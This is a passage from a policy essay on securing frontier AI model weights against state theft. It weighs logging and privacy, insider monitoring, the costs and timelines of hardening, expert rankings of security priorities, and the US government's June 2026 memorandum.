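The best reply is to record less. An entry about the weight file needs the file's hash and size but none of its contents, and the tool that writes the entry can remove passwords first. The developer can store encrypted copies of the full transcripts elsewhere and put only the transcripts' hashes in the log.

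An attacker can recover a short input from its hash by guessing. If a log entry contains only the hash of one of 500 employees' names, anyone can hash all 500 names and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each name before hashing it prevents this.

These measures don't help when investigators need the full transcripts, as they did in July. Someone has to keep them and protect them almost as carefully as the weights. Deleting the transcripts early would reduce the risk of theft, but the Medicare breach suggests that developers should keep them for at least several months.

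### Staff under surveillance

A log that ties every action to a person also lets a company monitor its staff. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's warning that audit records can reveal personal information, especially if they record when and how people use a system. NIST has a control for limiting personal details in logs and tells organisations to consult lawyers before recording whole sessions.

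For the weights themselves, the objection is fairly weak. Few people have access, they know the company records their access, and copying a frontier model is not really a private matter. Individual records also protect staff. In the shared-account example, four innocent engineers remain under suspicion, but separate logins would probably clear them within minutes.

Insider-threat programmes go much further. NIST's text in the SL5 draft says conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede some insider crimes, and suggests using personnel records to focus monitoring. It acknowledges that this could raise significant privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues would monitor people more closely the more access they have, but leave the techniques and thresholds to a separate document.

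Such monitoring would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a spy, and a program flags 90 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 11 people, ten of them innocent. Some might be researchers who had openly criticised the company's safety decisions, and a manager could use the alert as a reason to remove them.

A developer can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve any search of an employee's records, one of them from outside the employee's management. The log should record these searches too. Because the law may require the developer to delete personal details, it can encrypt each person's details under a separate key and build the hash tree from the encrypted text. Destroying a person's key then makes their details unreadable, while the hashes still match and the rest of the log remains verifiable.

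## Whether developers should harden now: the argument and its objections

Protection against states is expensive, slows research and puts staff under closer watch, so developers are tempted to put it off until they clearly need it. The case for starting now has five premises:

1. Model weights concentrate great value in one file.
2. Capable states will try to take that file.
3. Present defences would not stop them.
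4. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare.
5. The cost is bearable.

If all five premises are true, a developer that waits for proof of danger will be years late. The fifth premise is the most doubtful. The third is the least disputed, since Anthropic itself says no frontier developer can yet withstand the most capable attackers.

### One file, and the know-how around it

Weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field by Gekker, Steratore and other specialists from RAND, the testing company Irregular and elsewhere. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of that spending.

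But a rival can also learn how to build the model. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems) cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, anyone who knew the new techniques could spend about $25 million to match a model that had cost $200 million to train two years earlier.

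RAND lists 44 ways to steal such insights. The experts it consulted rated methods that rely on people, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Staff also give ideas away by accident in conference talks and casual conversation, and a cap on outgoing data does not prevent this.

This is a good reason to protect insights as well as weights, but not to leave the weights exposed. RAND's five security levels for insights build on its levels for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A company can choose a different level for each, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. The first two insight levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The top two could restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communication, because ideas are spread across people and documents. Weights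 are easier to defend because the file can stay in one building.

Someone who steals only an idea still has to pay for a training run, so weights are especially valuable to a state that is short of chips.

### Whether a state would bother

In 2024, US intelligence agencies named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services, according to Gekker and colleagues. Their experts consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. The paper also cites the US Justice Department's 2026 announcement that a former Google engineer had been found guilty of economic espionage and stealing confidential AI technology. None of this shows that a state has copied a frontier model's weights, although RAND has warned that most state operations never become public.

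A state might decide that the weights aren't worth stealing because they lose value quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Two months later, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, predicted a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos by early 2027, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. If Chinese companies are about to build an equally capable model, and perhaps publish its weights, a billion-dollar theft looks wasteful.

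These estimates of the lead could be too high or too low. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China might have much better models in private, while others doubt that it has the computing power to compete at the frontier.

A developer's models could be worth stealing even if its lead is short. An intruder who stays in the developer's network can take each new model as it appears and never fall behind. A short lead also matters more once AI does much of the research. If a model tripled the speed of research (an illustrative figure), a six-month lead would equal 18 months of progress at the old speed.

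Weights that lose value quickly are also easier to defend, since they only have to stay secret until rivals catch up. Copying the one-terabyte file would take nine months, for example, if outgoing data were capped at about 343 kilobits per second. Developers should concentrate their protection on the newest models and relax it as models age.

### Why companies may not fix this themselves

Supporters of light regulation argue that companies already have good reasons to protect their models. They would rely on those incentives, and on export controls to slow China down. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributes this view to AI companies, their lobbyists, and some policymakers and conservatives.

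Sella Nevo gives two reasons to doubt it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo directs a RAND research centre and co-wrote RAND's 2024 study on securing weights. The first is that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

Suppose better security costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion and everyone else $10 billion, the company can expect to save only $600 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. Society, including the company, could expect to save $2.6 billion. These figures are illustrative, but the company's expected savings will be smaller than society's whenever outsiders bear much of the harm.

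The second reason is that a company that spends heavily on security may lose ground to competitors that don't. Nevo points to the companies' published policies as evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's policy included no specific security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism much more likely.

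### Years to build

Nevo wrote that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to. If a secure site takes three years to build and another six months to bring into use, a company that started in December 2026 would be ready in June 2030. That is later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

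A company that starts early might build the wrong thing. It might order thousands of special racks now and regret it, because training methods could change before the building opens, and the SL5 draft leaves open whether its rules would allow training across several sites.

Both the Task Force and Nevo answer that developers should make stronger security possible now without using all of it yet. Nevo would begin with small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them. Staff could test designs there, and a pilot site could house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected. This is a good answer for buildings and chip contracts, where delay is hardest to make up.

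### The price of falling behind

Brianna Rosen thinks the companies' defences are far too weak, but she accepts that better ones would slow the companies down at a real economic cost, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Security experts cited in the same article blame the weak defences on cost, competition and a lack of government involvement.

If hardening causes careful developers to fall behind, the most capable model may end up with a developer that protects it badly, which could make a damaging theft more likely.

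A rough calculation shows how much slowdown a developer could accept. Suppose it is six months ahead, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If hardening cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 percent to 5 percent, it saves an average of 1.5 months of lead a year. Hardening is then worthwhile if it slows development by less than 12.5 percent. A 10 percent slowdown would lose 1.2 months a year, and a 20 percent slowdown would lose 2.4.

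That calculation includes only the developer's position in the race. It omits the harm a thief could do with the model, which is a reason to harden. It also assumes that the thief is the developer's main rival. If another American company is the bigger competitive threat, preventing theft by China does little to protect the developer's lead.

Confidential computing may be an exception to the usual trade-off. Gekker and colleagues point out that customers increasingly want proof that an AI company's staff can't read their data, and TEEs can provide it. TEEs also let a company run its model on a customer's machines without handing over readable weights. Because these capabilities help win business, competition may encourage companies to adopt confidential computing.

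### Whether any defence can keep a state out

Some sceptics in online forums think nobody can protect model weights in daily use from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. They also expect companies to reject the strictest rules, adopt weaker ones and claim these are just as good.

The first point is probably right if security means certainty, but supporters don't promise certainty. The SL5 draft describes its goal as protection that could "plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. A defence with a 10 percent chance of failing each year would protect a model for two years 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a defence with a 50 percent chance of failing each year. That difference matters a lot for a model that is valuable for only a year or two.

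Hardening can also force an attacker to mount a much bigger operation. A state that can run over a hundred smaller operations a year can afford few billion-dollar ones, so it would have to choose among its targets.

The worry about weak substitutes is harder to dismiss, particularly as the SL5 draft lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and real employees' credentials. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. A company that failed such a test couldn't easily pass off a weak substitute as equivalent.

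If the sceptics are right, the alternatives are to avoid building the most dangerous models or to deter thieves. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the US commit to responses such as sanctions. They say the government can usually identify who was behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. Good logs would help provide that proof, so even deterrence needs some of the same controls.

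### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Stronger security lets fewer people see what a developer is doing, and the test incidents of 2026 show why this is a problem. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them". He added that nobody knew how common autonomous hacking by AI was.

Arnold has written extensively about the harm government secrecy does, yet he wants military-grade protection for advanced models. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but argues that it can't stop espionage.

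Security and outside scrutiny conflict less if developers keep secret only what a thief could use, such as weights, keys and guard schedules. They can still publish incident reports and admit independent evaluators. The conflict would be greater in the full-scale, government-owned secure data centres that Nevo proposes, because outsiders would need consent from both the company and the state, either of which might have mistakes to hide.

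### How specialists rank confidential computing

Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing, which means running programs inside TEEs, as the fourth most important priority in AI security. To produce the ranking, they:

1. interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects
2. held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5
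3. converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them
4. asked seven more experts how much effort each project would take
5. counted the serious efforts already under way.

They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
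| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Security audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Government-supported background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |

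Confidential computing has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. The formula penalises projects that are difficult or that other people are already working on, and large AI and cloud companies are already working on this one, so the low score doesn't mean the technology works badly. The score is useful to a funder choosing a new project, but importance matters more to a developer deciding how to protect its own weights.

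Confidential computing's exact rank means little. Its average of 42.73 is what 11 raters would produce if four gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. If one more had given it a 5, its average would have been 50.9 and it would have ranked first. The raters' unusually close agreement that it matters is better evidence than its rank.

The agenda is also not an independent check on the case for hardening. Nevo is one of its senior authors, and three other authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of audits and attack tests the agenda recommends. The authors disclose this conflict and had RAND's outside reviewers look for its effects.

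### The dispute over government's role

Nevo wants the White House to lead a two- to three-year national sprint, with steps in five areas:

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | Help companies audit their code, and develop tools to rewrite insecure programs |
| Hardware | Share some of the government's anti-tamper technology, and trace where components come from |
| Staff | Design better screening, and help employees who receive threats |
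| Buildings | Study what is feasible, run pilots, then build full-scale secure data centres |
| Operations | Attack important systems as a test, and share intelligence about threats |

The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that they are unlikely to exist without government support.

Sharing classified threat information is probably the least controversial part. Rosen says companies need it, and the workshop ranked it second. But a company can use it only if some of its employees are cleared to read it. Nevo suggests faster clearances for key staff and cites the US nuclear industry as a precedent for screening private employees. Companies may not be able to do wider vetting well enough alone, and it might also require changes to employment law.

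The sharpest disagreement is over whether standards should be mandatory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes that NIST develop a standard for AI data centres and that governments move production of important components out of China. RAND, by contrast, intended its security levels as guidance, and Nevo leaves open whether the government should require stronger security, reward it or leave it voluntary.

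If companies underinvest in security because of competition and because others bear much of the harm, a rule for all of them makes sense. Spending more on security would then no longer put a company at a disadvantage to its American rivals, though it still could against foreign ones. SL3 is the sensible place to start, since RAND has published controls that it thinks companies can adopt within a year. Making SL5 compulsory would be premature while its draft still has many open questions.

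### What the June 2026 memorandum asks

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The text, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives government agencies four tasks that bear on securing AI systems:

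| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Plan for more computing power, including high-security AI facilities and a national security test range | 3 September |
| Form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI | 3 October |
| Draft a joint strategy and baseline AI security practices for national security agencies | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including high-security ones | 3 October |

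The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, research that companies can't do alone and better protection for data centres. These measures overlap with much of Nevo's sprint. But the memorandum doesn't mention model weights or RAND's levels, and it doesn't require any developer to improve its security. The new facilities also depend on funding from Congress. Two months after the deadline for partnerships, Rosen was still calling for companies to receive classified threat assessments.

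One clause could even weaken a developer's control. The White House wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A developer that can revoke a model's decryption key can do this, so the developer and the government would have to agree on who may revoke the key if, for example, someone steals it from a military site.

### What should change people's minds

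| Question | Supporters of hardening now should reconsider if | Sceptics should reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it slow research? | Teams in a trial enclave lose a fifth of their output or more | They lose 5 percent or less |
| Does it work? | Government testers repeatedly steal a decoy file from a well-run pilot within weeks | Skilled testers fail after a year of serious attempts |
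| How long do weights stay valuable? | Open models consistently match the best closed ones within weeks | The gap grows to a year or more, or AI starts to speed up research greatly |
| Are states trying? | Thorough searches by several developers, with access to classified intelligence, find no attempts | Investigators publish good evidence that a state has copied frontier weights |
| Will rivals do the same? | Major competitors refuse and pull ahead | A law or an agreement that outsiders can check covers them all |

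Developers could run the first two tests without waiting for a theft or a new law. A developer could start measuring the slowdown with one research team, and NSPM-11 already lists joint attack exercises among the possible partnerships.
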